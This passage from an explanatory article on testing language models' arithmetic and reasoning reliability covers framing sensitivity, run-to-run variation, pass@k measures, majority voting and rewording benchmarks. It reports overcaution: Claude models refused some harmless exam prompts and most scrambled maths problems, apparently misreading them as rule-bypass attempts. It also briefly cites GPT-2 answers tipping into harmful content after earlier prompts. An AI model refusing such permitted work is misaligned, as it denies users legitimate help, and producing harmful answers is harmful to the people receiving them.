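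Woolf then replaced the opening with "My cat just jumped on my keyboard and this strange equation popped up??" without changing the mathematics. He reports similar conclusions overall, and Nemotron 3 Ultra still rejected the determinant. But GLM 5.2 overcame its doubts, and Mercury 2, which had also rejected the formula, now called the expression "perfectly consistent". MiniMax M3 answered this time and accepted that the formula was locally reversible everywhere, but did not mention the conjecture.

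These changes look like framing sensitivity. A plausible reason is that the new prompt, besides crediting a cat, left out the name of the Jacobian conjecture, which was a strong cue that the problem was supposed to be open. However, each model answered each prompt only once, so run-to-run variation could also explain the changes.

The confirmations need a control too, because both prompts stated that the determinant was −2, and a model could agree without calculating it. One option is to change 2x to 3x in the last line of the formula. The determinant is then −3 at (0, 0, 0) but still −2 at (1, −1, 0), so a model that calculated it would object. A separate prompt asking only for the determinant of the original formula, with no story and no claimed answer, would show which of the five rejecting models could do the algebra.

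### 9.11 and 9.9

In the best-known arithmetic failure of 2024, language models claimed that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. The Star covered it that July in *Maths test stumps AI models* (2024). *Order Matters in Hallucination* (Xie, 2024) reports that nearly all large models gave this answer, and reproduces it with GPT-4o and Llama 3.

Xie noticed that the wrong replies always began with the answer. When he asked Claude "Which one is larger, 9.9 or 9.11?", it compared the digits after the decimal point and correctly chose 9.9. When he asked for the answer first and the logic afterwards, it chose 9.11, then rewrote 9.9 as 9.90 and still concluded that 9.11 was larger. A model that answers first can't use the reasoning it writes afterwards, and its answer can influence that reasoning. Claude evidently had a working method for this comparison, so missing understanding is a poor explanation of its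 mistake.

The effect was much less clear when Xie tried both orders on four sets of multiple-choice questions with four models. Reasoning first was more accurate in seven of the 16 comparisons, answering first was more accurate in eight, and one was a tie. On MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, reasoning first raised every model's accuracy by 2 to 6 percentage points. A reader who had seen only the two replies about 9.11 would have expected a far larger and more general benefit.

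Reasoning first does not always prevent the error either. *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025) includes a reply in which the small model Qwen2.5-7B reasoned that .11 is greater than .8 because 11 is greater than 8. The model seems to have consistently applied a wrong rule for decimals. In *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025), an even smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, compared 8.11 and 8.9 correctly by first writing 8.9 as 8.90.

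One common explanation is that models split the numbers into tokens in an unhelpful way. According to *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), a model often receives 9.11 as "9", "." and "11", and 9.9 as "9", "." and "9", and then compares the last tokens. But *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (2025) found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct always got the comparison of 9.8 and 9.11 wrong in its standard chat format, and always got it right when the same question followed a plain "Q:". The numbers were the same in both prompts, so the way they are split may well contribute but can't be the whole explanation. Unlike the original anecdotes, this result is good evidence of framing sensitivity, though only for one small model and one question.

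The original question also doesn't say whether the numbers are decimals or software versions. Liang (2025) points out in *9.9 vs 9.11* that the answer is different for versions, where 9.11 comes after 9.9. A model trained on a lot of text about software might favour that order. But this does not excuse replies like Claude's, which explicitly compared tenths and hundredths and got the result wrong.

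More recent models seem to handle the question easily. In Opper's *Is 9.11 bigger than 9.9?*, all four models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3, correctly answered no. But each model answered only once, and the question had been famous for about two years.

### Selection, missing details and repairs

Failures become famous because they are striking, which makes them a poor guide to how often models fail. If people ask a model a million easy arithmetic questions and it gets one in 10,000 wrong, they will see 100 wrong answers. Screenshots of a few could convince many readers that the model cannot do arithmetic, although it was right 99.99% of the time.

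This selection can also affect a benchmark. Kelly and colleagues designed their elementary test starting from failures widely shared on X and Reddit. They wrote new questions and kept one only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four attempts and reviewers thought such a failure would look absurd. Scores therefore measure performance on questions chosen partly because a model had failed them. Even so, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98.3% on the mathematical and symbolic part, where a single error in 16 attempts at four similar questions fails the whole group. GPT-6 Luna, a much weaker model, scored 30.0%. People working with pen and paper also got some of these easy-looking questions wrong, answering about 80% of the 315 candidates correctly.

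Selection distorts impressions of success in the same way. Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, therefore drew 200 recent conjectures at random instead of relying on announced results. GPT models proposed a proof or counterexample for 125 of them. Some of the counterexamples, such as a graph with only one vertex, were probably possible only because whoever posed the conjecture had forgotten to state a condition.

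Many reports also lack the details needed to repeat them. A commenter on Gasarch's post wrote that Claude had repeatedly confused the unit 1-disk (the numbers from −1 to 1) with the unit interval (the numbers from 0 to 1), yet had proved nontrivial theorems for the same person. The confusion recurred in different sessions, which makes pure chance less likely. But the comment does not give the prompts or the model version, so readers cannot tell whether something in the conversation caused it.

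Once a failure is famous, a later success is hard to interpret too, because developers may have trained the model on that question. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) discusses the question of how many Rs are in "strawberry", which models used to answer with two instead of three. By November 2025 the leading models got it right when asked directly, but Rabe and colleagues could still easily get wrong answers from ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini with small variations, such as a misspelling with an extra R. They also present screenshots from January 2026 as evidence that developers had trained the answer into recent models. Their variations are also hand-picked failures, so they show that the skill was unreliable but not how often it failed.

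A better test of whether a developer has fixed the underlying fault is to ask lesser-known questions of the same kind, such as whether 14.7 is greater than 14.12. Testers can begin to distinguish a lasting weakness from an unlucky reply if they repeat each question in fresh conversations and record the exact prompt, the model version listed by the provider and the tools available.

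## Asking the same question many times

Repeating an identical prompt can separate run-to-run variation from consistent failure, although it cannot show why a consistent failure occurs.

### Why identical prompts give different answers

Most of the variation comes from sampling, and setting the temperature to zero removes it. The rest comes from rounding. A computer keeps only a fixed number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds back to 100, and adding another 0.4 still leaves 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

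In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, Horace He argues that the order changes between runs because of other users' requests. A server processes requests from many people together in a batch, and the software divides up its sums differently for batches of different sizes. The answer to one person's prompt can therefore depend on how busy the service is at that moment. A common explanation is that the many processors on a graphics chip finish their work in an unpredictable order, but He argues that this is mostly wrong, since repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same chip gives exactly the same result every time.

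He gave the open model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are true, so variation need not involve an error. When He used software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a separate speed test, the best version of that software took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar option for SGLang, a widely used program for running models. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (November 2026) reports that ordinary systems still vary.

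Rounding matters only when two tokens are almost tied, but this can happen many times in a long derivation. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four small models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. At one point where two runs diverged, "know" was about six percentage points more likely than "have" in the first run, while "have" was a hundredth of a point more likely in the second. The accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on the 2024 AIME, a set of 30 competition problems, had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 combinations, or nearly three problems. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation was only 1 point. Calculating with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones removed nearly all the variation.

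Users often cannot set the temperature to zero. According to Microsoft, OpenAI's reasoning models do not support the temperature setting, and OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, warns that Claude Opus 4.7 silently ignores it. This is inconvenient for users who must reproduce an output exactly, such as some financial firms.

Temperature zero is not always the most accurate setting. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared temperatures in 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware, and zero gave the best accuracy in 60% of them. The differences in accuracy were usually small.

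Changing the temperature hardly affects some failures. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on formal problems about preferences. On one difficult subset, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% at temperature one and 3% at zero, while OSS-120B scored 3% at both. In 60 further comparisons, the correct answer was that the stated preferences did not settle which option was better, but neither model gave that answer at either temperature. Run-to-run variation does not explain these results, but either missing understanding or sensitivity to framing could.

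### Success at least once and success every time

Researchers summarise repeated trials with two measures. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct, and pass^k is the probability that all k are correct. Suppose a model has attempted a prompt n times and got c attempts right. The estimates come from imagining that someone picks k of those n attempts at random, without picking any of them twice:

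pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, which is zero if b is greater than a. The first formula subtracts from 1 the chance that all k chosen attempts are wrong. The second gives the chance that all of them are right.

If five of six attempts are correct and k = 4, there are C(6, 4) = 15 ways to choose four attempts. Only one attempt is wrong, so every choice includes at least one correct attempt, and pass@4 is 1. Five of the 15 choices contain only correct attempts, so pass^4 is 5/15, or 1/3. The table gives the other cases.

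| Correct attempts out of six | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 17% | 67% | 0% |
| 2 | 33% | 93% | 0% |
| 3 | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 4 | 67% | 100% | 7% |
| 5 | 83% | 100% | 33% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A model that is right half the time gets the same pass@4 score as one that is always right and the same pass^4 score as one that is never right. A gap between the two scores indicates run-to-run variation.

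Pass^k falls quickly when a model must succeed on several prompts. If a model gets five of six attempts right on each of four prompts, the chance that four attempts drawn from the six are all correct is 1/3 for one prompt and (1/3)⁴, or about 0.012, for all four prompts, even though 83% of its answers are right.

These estimates come from few attempts, so the figure for a single prompt can be far off. A model whose true success rate is 5/6 would get all four new attempts right 48% of the time, not 33%. The formula is still correct on average, because such a model sometimes gets all six right and then scores 100%.

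### Humanity's First Exam

Kelly and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, released *Humanity's First Exam*, a test of elementary tasks, on 24 November 2026. It contains 544 prompts in 136 families, each with an original prompt and three variants that rename things, reorder clauses or change the layout of an image. A variant may have a different answer from the original, so comparing them does not test framing alone.

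Each of the 18 models answered every prompt six times, in separate conversations and without search or code execution. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared the answers with a key. The main score is the estimated probability that a model answers all four prompts in a family correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row.

| Model and reasoning setting | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 | All 16 right | All 16 right, mathematical and algorithmic |
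|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, highest | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% | 98.3% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, low | 94.9% | 97.9% | 90.7% | 74.3% | 57.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, highest | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, highest | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% | 83.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna, highest | 74.8% | 85.4% | 60.9% | 25.6% | 30.0% |

On average across the 18 models, about half the shortfall in the main score came from prompts that a model failed in all six runs, and the rest from prompts that it failed in only some runs. The split differs between models. GPT-6.2 Astra's pass@4 and pass^4 are almost equal at its highest setting, so nearly all of its few failures were consistent. GPT-6 Luna's are 24.5 points apart, which indicates a lot of variation between runs.

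Six runs cannot establish that a model always fails. A model that solves a prompt 20% of the time has about a 26% chance of failing six times in a row, so some failures that look consistent probably don't happen every time.

Kelly and colleagues conclude that when leading models fail elementary tasks, the cause is rarely a lack of capability. One of their reasons is that the top models solve 99.3% to 100% of families at least once. This is weak evidence, because one correct answer out of 16 counts as solving a family, even if the model fails one of the four prompts every time. A better reason is that the failures hardly cluster. A model that lacked a skill would tend to fail several prompts in the same family. Gemini 4 Carbon gave 16 correct answers for 80.5% of families, close to the 77.4% expected if failures on the four prompts were unrelated. Among the top 12 models, most families with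 any failure had only one prompt that the model ever failed, and it answered the other three correctly in all six runs.

Different models often failed the same prompt. In one family of spatial prompts, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, with 78 wrong answers in 108 runs, while the other three variants together produced 11. So many models would not fail the same variant by chance, so it probably has some difficulty that the others lack, such as a partly hidden object.

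Human accuracy was lower than one might expect. Four people attempted each original prompt once, with pen and paper but no calculator or search engine, and were right 90.8% of the time. Kelly and colleagues had already removed every prompt that fewer than three of the four solved, which raised this figure. People did not attempt the variants or answer the same question repeatedly, so there is no human figure to compare with the 92.4%. If each answer had an independent 90.8% chance of being right, all 16 answers in a run would be right only about 21% of the time. Someone who understood the task would probably do better, because their answers would not be independent.

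#### The effect of more reasoning

Most models have a setting for how much they write before answering. GPT-6.2 Astra wrote an average of 204 tokens of reasoning at its highest setting and 14 at its low one. Its score on the mathematical and algorithmic families was 98.3% at the highest setting and 57.2% at the low one. Across all 544 prompts, however, it solved 97.9% at least once in four attempts (pass@4) at both settings. Only the share it solved on all four attempts (pass^4) fell, so the model could solve about as many prompts with little reasoning as with more, but less reliably.

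Other models show a similar effect. Gemini 4 Carbon fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on the mathematical and algorithmic families but lost only about 3 points on the visual ones. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 69.6% on the mathematical and algorithmic families at its highest setting and 2.2% with no reasoning at all. Gemini 4 Neon barely changed, but it still wrote 787 tokens on average at its low setting. When a model seems not to understand a simple procedure, the cause may therefore only be too little reasoning.

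Extra steps do not prevent every mistake. Kelly and colleagues used a second model to classify the errors and found 132 mistakes in carrying out a simple text procedure, mostly by the smallest models. In 42 of these, the model derived the correct result step by step and then gave a different final answer.

#### Refusals and the choice of prompts

Some failed runs contained no wrong answer. About 3% of the failures were refusals, in which the provider's safety system blocked the response, and another 2% reached the length limit before giving an answer. All the refusals came from Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 5.5 refused in 1.6% of its runs, which lowered its main score from 67.4% to 63.0%, because a single refusal makes a whole sequence of 16 runs count as a failure. Kelly and colleagues reasonably count refusals as failures of reliability, but refusals are not hallucinations or signs of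 missing understanding.

The exam contains far more questions that models answer unreliably than a random sample of easy questions would, because Kelly and colleagues filtered the original prompts for failures, as described earlier, and also filtered the variants in a similar way with seven models. Suppose that every model gets a certain question wrong in 5% of runs. With 20 attempts, four by each of five models, that question has a 64% chance of passing the first filter, while a question with an error rate of 0.1% has a 2% chance. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the prompts were complete, so the filtering did not target them directly, though newer models may share weaknesses with their predecessors.

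About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction, so the overall scores are a poor measure of mathematical reliability. Even in the "mathematical and algorithmic" category, only eight of the 40 families test arithmetic or quantitative concepts. The rest involve tasks such as sorting lists, editing strings and obeying formatting rules. GPT-6.2 Astra's 98.3% is good evidence that it follows simple symbolic procedures reliably, but weaker evidence of how well it handles longer mathematical arguments.

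### What majority voting can repair

An obvious remedy for variation is to ask several times and take the most common answer, a method called self-consistency. Suppose that a model is right with probability p in each run, that the runs are independent, and that there is only one possible wrong answer. The majority of five votes is right if at least three are, which has the probability

C(5, 3)p³(1 − p)² + C(5, 4)p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

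At p = 0.8 the three terms are 0.205, 0.410 and 0.328, so voting raises accuracy from 80% to 94%. At p = 0.2 it lowers accuracy from 20% to 6%. Voting makes the model's most common answer even more likely, so it removes occasional errors but makes an error almost certain when the model is usually wrong.

A model's average accuracy doesn't show which effect will dominate. A model that is right 90% of the time on each of nine questions and 10% of the time on a tenth has an average accuracy of 82%. Five votes raise that to about 89%, but no number of votes can raise it above 90%, because the majority will almost always be wrong on the tenth question. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that, in general, the error rate approaches the share of cases in which a single vote is right less than half the time as the number of votes grows.

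*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) measured the effect of voting using 64 answers to each of 198 hard multiple-choice science questions. For the small model Qwen2.5-7B, voting lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the questions. Average accuracy still rose from 34.2% to 36.9%, because voting helped a lot on a minority of questions. The most common answer from such a weak model is often wrong, so voting should harm a stronger model on far fewer questions.

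When a question has more than two possible answers, the effect of voting also depends on whether the wrong answers agree. If a model is right 20% of the time and never gives the same wrong answer twice, two correct votes out of five are enough to win, so voting raises its accuracy to at least 26%. Voting would lower its accuracy to 6% if its wrong answers were all the same.

Written reasoning seems to make a model's wrong answers match more often. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared the same Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off. On the competition problems in MATH-500, two wrong answers from the 8-billion-parameter model to the same problem matched 38% of the time without reasoning and 51% with it. But reasoning also made the models right more often, and the share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were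 correct fell from 37% to 14%, averaged over five benchmarks and two model sizes. The two effects roughly cancelled out. A unanimous wrong answer from a reasoning model is therefore less surprising than the model's overall accuracy might suggest, though it should also be rarer.

Weighting the votes by how confident the model seemed was not significantly better than a plain vote in any of the 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark that Althoubi tested.

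Correlated errors also reduce what extra votes are worth. If ρ is the average correlation between the errors of any two votes, *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), on a mathematics competition for AI systems, gives the effective number of votes as

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Eight votes with a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones. The same study found that telling each copy of the model to use a different strategy was not an effective way to make the errors more independent.

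Polling different models doesn't always help either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a vote among 15 models on a legal test was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Yet for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right.

A reliable check can pick out a single correct answer that a majority vote would reject. If a model is right 20% of the time, five independent attempts contain at least one correct answer with probability 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. A majority vote over those attempts is right only 6% of the time when there are two possible answers. If a proof checker can recognise the correct attempt, pass@k is the relevant measure and the failed attempts only take up time. A user who asks once and cannot check the answer depends on pass@1.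 The same model can therefore be productive in formally checked mathematics and still be unreliable in conversation.

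## Rewording a problem without changing its mathematics

Repeating a prompt shows how much a model's answers vary under one wording. To find out whether the wording itself matters, a tester has to change it while keeping the mathematics the same. This is difficult because many edits that look harmless also make the problem harder.

### Kinds of change

A simple word problem might read, "Mia buys 7 boxes of 12 pencils and gives away 15 pencils. How many does she have left?" The answer is 7 × 12 − 15 = 69. Researchers have changed problems like this in at least seven ways.

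| Change | Example | Same answer? | Same difficulty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New names | Mia becomes Tomas, and pencils become marbles | Yes | Very nearly |
| New numbers | 7 boxes become 8 | No | Only if the new arithmetic is as easy |
| Irrelevant sentence | "Five of the pencils are shorter than the rest." | Yes | No, because the solver must decide whether it matters |
| Paraphrase | "After buying 7 boxes of 12 pencils, Mia gives 15 away. What remains?" | Yes, if the meaning survives | Usually |
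| Typing errors | "Mia buyss 7 boxs of 12 pencils" | Yes, if the text is still readable | Slightly harder to read |
| Reordering or encoding | Every word spelled backwards | Yes, if the solver can undo it | No, because the solver must decode it first |
| Unrelated problems earlier in the context | Three geometry questions come first | Yes | The problem is no harder, but there is more to read and perhaps more to do |

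Changing the numbers in a problem can leave its method and difficulty the same, so it is still useful even though it doesn't change the framing. The next section covers prompts that assert something false, which raise a separate problem.

### Subtracting run-to-run variation

Suppose a tester gives a model the pencil problem and three rewordings of it, each version ten times in separate conversations. The counts below are invented, and for simplicity every wrong answer is 64.

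| Wording | Answers of 69 | Answers of 64 | Disagreement within this wording | Disagreement with the original | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9 | 1 | 20% | | |
| New names | 9 | 1 | 20% | 18% | −2% |
| Paraphrase | 8 | 2 | 36% | 26% | −2% |
| Irrelevant sentence | 3 | 7 | 47% | 66% | 33% |

Disagreement within a wording is the chance that two different runs of it, picked at random, give different answers. Ten runs make 45 pairs. For the original wording, nine of those pairs include the one wrong answer, so the disagreement is 9/45, or 20%. Disagreement with the original is the chance that a random run of the original and a random run of the rewording give different answers. For the paraphrase, this is (9 × 2 + 1 × 8)/100, or 26%.

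Two runs of the same wording differ about as often by chance alone. The corrected rate subtracts this background:

corrected rate = disagreement between the wordings − average disagreement within them

For the paraphrase, the rate is 26% − (20% + 36%)/2, or about −2%. A true rate cannot be negative, so this is sampling error around a value near zero. For the irrelevant sentence, the rate is 66% − (20% + 47%)/2, or about 33%, so the wording probably matters here. If the wording made no difference, counts as far apart as 9 and 3 out of ten would occur only about 2% of the time.

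With unlimited runs, the corrected rate would equal

½ Σₐ (p(a) − q(a))²

where p(a) and q(a) are the probabilities of answer a under the two wordings. It is 0 when both wordings produce the same answers in the same proportions, and 1 when each wording always produces one answer and the two answers differ. It does not indicate which wording is better, so a tester should also report the accuracy under each, which here falls from 90% to 30%.

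### GSM-Symbolic and the irrelevant clause

In October 2024 Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple released *GSM-Symbolic*, the test that made such experiments famous. They turned 100 school word problems from GSM8K, a standard collection, into templates with blanks for names and numbers, then filled in each template 50 times to make 50 sets of 100 problems. Scores varied from set to set, and most models did worse on average than on the original problems, especially when the numbers changed. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were reproducing steps from their training data instead of reasoning.

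The variation between sets is weaker evidence than it looks. For two small models, the best and worst sets were about 12 and 15 percentage points apart. But a model with a fixed 80% chance of solving every problem would have scores with a standard deviation of 4 points on sets of 100, and its best and worst of 50 sets would typically be about 18 points apart by chance. The lower averages are more convincing because so many models showed them, although all the comparisons rest on the same 100 original problems. The new numbers may also have made the arithmetic harder. Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, object to tests of this kind in general because a failure after the numbers change could come from either the reasoning or the calculation.

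Luck cannot explain the results of a second test, in which Mirzadeh and colleagues added to each problem a clause that seemed relevant but did not affect the answer. In their best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The total is 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Accuracy fell by up to about 65 percentage points, and even o1-preview, an early reasoning model, lost 17.5.

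These models could evidently add, since they solved the same problems without the clause. A plausible explanation is that they relied on a surface pattern: nearly every number in a school word problem matters, so a model trained on thousands of them learns to use all the numbers. Pupils learn the same habit, however, and a reader could reasonably assume that the problem mentions the small kiwis because they should not be counted.

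### How many sisters does Alice's brother have?

A puzzle that first circulated in 2024 has no distracting clauses. Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and the question is how many sisters her brother has. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister. *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) tested four versions with different small numbers, running each at least 30 times per model and style of instruction.

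In 60 runs per version, GPT-4 was almost always right on one version of the problem and almost always wrong on another. Encouraging careful thought in the prompt, rather than demanding only the answer, made little difference. If each reply is scored as right or wrong, the corrected rate for those two versions is close to its maximum of 1, so run-to-run variation does not explain the difference between them.

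Nezhurina and colleagues also checked whether the models had trouble with the text or the basic operations. They kept the opening sentence and changed the question:

- How many brothers does Alice's sister have? (N)
- How many siblings does Alice have? (N + M)
- How many girls are there in total? (M + 1)

Models solved all of these without the large swings. The last control is especially informative because it has the same answer as the puzzle and also requires counting Alice herself. GPT-4 could therefore read the sentence, do the sum and recognise Alice as a girl, but could not reliably combine these steps to work out how many sisters her brother has. It seems to have lacked a general method for that relation, which is closer to missing understanding than to framing sensitivity.

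A model can answer one version of a problem correctly without knowing the method. If Alice has four brothers and three sisters, and the question is how many sisters her brother has, a model that repeats the number of brothers will answer 4 and be right. Testers should choose numbers for which the obvious wrong rules give wrong answers.

Reasoning models such as o1-mini, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 did better on average, but their accuracy still varied strongly between versions of the puzzle and of related puzzles. Later results are harder to interpret because the puzzle became well known. Nezhurina and colleagues suspect that it had leaked into training data, partly because of how Claude 3.5 Sonnet performed on versions from before and after its release. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B on such puzzles, it went from almost no correct answers to strong performance.

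Current models probably do much better on both kinds of problem. One sign of this is GPT-6.2 Astra's nearly perfect score on the mathematical part of *Humanity's First Exam*, which includes renamed and reordered variants, though the exam reuses neither test.

### Brittlebench

A larger study covers most of the milder changes. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, applied 15 edits to six sets of multiple-choice questions, only one of which, MathQA, is specifically mathematical. The edits fall into four groups:

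- Word-level changes, such as typing errors, extra spaces, merged or split words, and the deletion of common words like "of".
- Padding, which puts five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the question.
- Additions, such as a persona for the model to adopt, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase.
- Paraphrases by GPT-4o, which replaced words, rearranged the syntax or reworded the question freely.

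A typing error can change the logic of a question, for example by splitting "greater than". Romanou and colleagues kept the typing errors from altering equations and had GPT-5 check 2,400 examples of the riskiest edits. It found only five in which an edit had damaged information needed for the answer.

Claude Opus 4.5 got 78.6% of the unedited questions right, averaged over the six sets. Its accuracy then changed as follows:

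| Edit | Change in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Runs of extra spaces | −6.5 |
| Common words deleted | −4.6 |
| Typing errors | −4.3 |
| Words merged | −1.9 |
| Words split | −1.9 |
| Quotation marks at both ends | −1.9 |
| Explanatory paraphrase added | −1.6 |
| Persona added | −1.0 |
| Emotional phrase added | −0.6 |
| Spaces around punctuation | −0.2 |
| Three kinds of paraphrase | −0.4 to +0.1 |
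| Line breaks at both ends | +1.0 |
| Spaces at both ends | +1.5 |

The typing errors were severe, since the default setting altered each word with 50% probability. A loss of only 4 points on such text suggests that the model is fairly robust to typing errors. GPT-5, run with minimal reasoning, was less robust. It lost 9.3 points to typing errors and up to 5.7 to paraphrase, although the paraphrase loss varied a great deal between question sets.

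#### Difficulty and wording

Average accuracy can hide changes that cancel out, as when a paraphrase turns ten right answers into wrong ones and ten wrong answers into right ones. Romanou and colleagues therefore divided the variance of a model's results into two parts. Let Y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Then

Var(Y) = (variance between questions of their average scores) + (average variance within a question across its wordings)

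The first part reflects the difficulty of the questions, and the second reflects their wording. A question that a model answers correctly under every wording, or under none, adds nothing to the second part. A question it answers correctly under half the wordings adds the most, 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

Wording accounted for more than a quarter of the variance for the commercial models and roughly half for most of the open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. For example, a model that is right 80% of the time has a total variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Wording would account for a quarter of that, or 0.04, if the model answered 16% of the questions correctly under half the wordings and incorrectly under the other half, and its results on the remaining questions never changed. Wording can therefore account for a quarter of the variance even when rewording lowers average accuracy only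 slightly.

These shares are upper limits because they may include variation between runs of the same wording. The full formula has a third term for that variation, but Romanou and colleagues ran each wording only once and could not separate it. They ran Claude Opus 4.5 at temperature zero, which should have kept it small. Variation between runs should affect the average drops less, because over thousands of questions it should raise scores about as often as it lowers them.

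Written reasoning helped Claude only a little. In a separate comparison on the most damaging word-level edits, Claude's accuracy fell by 2.8 points without written reasoning and by 2.4 points with it.

The most relevant results for mathematics come from two open-weight models on GSM8K. Padding cut Qwen-32B's accuracy from 65% to 20%, while Llama-3.3-70B lost less than 5 points. Additions to the prompt lowered Qwen's score by 11 points but raised Llama's by 12. A few line breaks or quotation marks at the ends of a problem cannot make its arithmetic harder, so missing understanding is a poor explanation for Qwen's loss. However, 65% is a low starting score for a model of that size on school problems, and the scoring program may have marked some correct answers wrong because it did not recognise their format.

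### Scrambled competition problems

Golikov and colleagues tested much more drastic changes on much harder mathematics. They transformed each problem from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions in 13 ways, always keeping the values, the logic and the answer. Every transformation is reversible, and the prompt told the model exactly how to undo all but one, which needed no explanation.

The mildest transformations insert "not not" before numbers and adjectives, replace words with their opposites and supply a list of definitions, or put meaningless brackets around terms. Others reverse the order of the sentences, the words, or the letters within each word. Three transformations mix in a second problem, alternating line by line, word by word or symbol by symbol, and tell the model to solve only the first. The last four write the text into a grid, for example in a zigzag or around the edge of a rectangle.

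GPT-5.4 lost 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro 8%, while Qwen3-30B lost 47% and the small model OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B lost 53%. All the models handled word substitutions relatively well, and the open-weight models did worst on text broken into separate characters.

Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, mainly because it refused most of the prompts that involved manipulating symbols. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified scrambled text as an attempt to bypass its rules. A single average would make Claude look similar to Nemotron, which attempted the problems and failed.

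The results for the frontier models are also relevant to the kiwi problem. A second problem is a far bigger distraction than a clause about small kiwis, but GPT-5.4 lost very little across all 13 transformations. The comparison isn't quite fair, however, because the prompt told the model which text to ignore, and the earlier models had no such instruction about the kiwis.

Golikov and colleagues' results do not establish their conclusion that the open-weight models' reasoning is overfitted to standard text, because a model that cannot decode a problem cannot reason about it. On the 2024 problems, Gemini scored 99% when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid and 65% when it ran up and down the columns. The words were the same both times, so the obvious explanation is that columns are harder for Gemini to read. Nemotron wrote an average of 27,000 tokens on problems whose text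 was arranged around a rectangle and solved none of them. Golikov and colleagues counted any answer that reached the limit of about 32,000 tokens as a failure.

The paper calls the decoding trivial for a person with pen and paper, but it gives no results for people. Most people would need some time to decode a long problem symbol by symbol, and would probably make mistakes.

### What comes before the question

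Researchers can also keep a problem's wording and change the text around it. In another experiment, Golikov and colleagues asked models to solve several unrelated competition problems in a single reply and scored only the last. All five open-weight models, with 7 billion to 120 billion parameters, were less accurate on the last problem when others came before it. The commercial models were less affected.

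Golikov and colleagues attribute the loss to attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. In the models they could examine, 10% to 16.5% of the attention in the middle and later layers went to the earlier problems while the model worked on the last one. This fits their explanation but does not prove it, because they did not show that reducing this attention restores accuracy. The model also had to solve the earlier problems itself, which made its reply longer and may have introduced mistakes. Putting short, correct solutions to those problems in the prompt would help separate the effect of irrelevant text from the effect of generating a long reply.

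A news report in October 2026 seemed to offer a more general account. In *A matematikusok rájöttek, mikor kezd el hibázni az AI* ("Mathematicians have worked out when AI starts to make mistakes"), Králl (2026) told Hungarian readers that it matters when one asks the same question. The researchers, Neil Johnson and Frank Yingjie Huo of George Washington University, are physicists rather than mathematicians. Their study appeared in the journal Patterns on 8 October, according to Live Science's *Simple math can predict when AI is about to go rogue*.

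*Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (Johnson and Huo, 2026), which is probably an earlier version, had circulated since February. In it, Johnson and Huo show that GPT-2's answers to questions about vaccines or hurting people could switch between acceptable and harmful, depending on what the user had already asked about the shape of the Earth.

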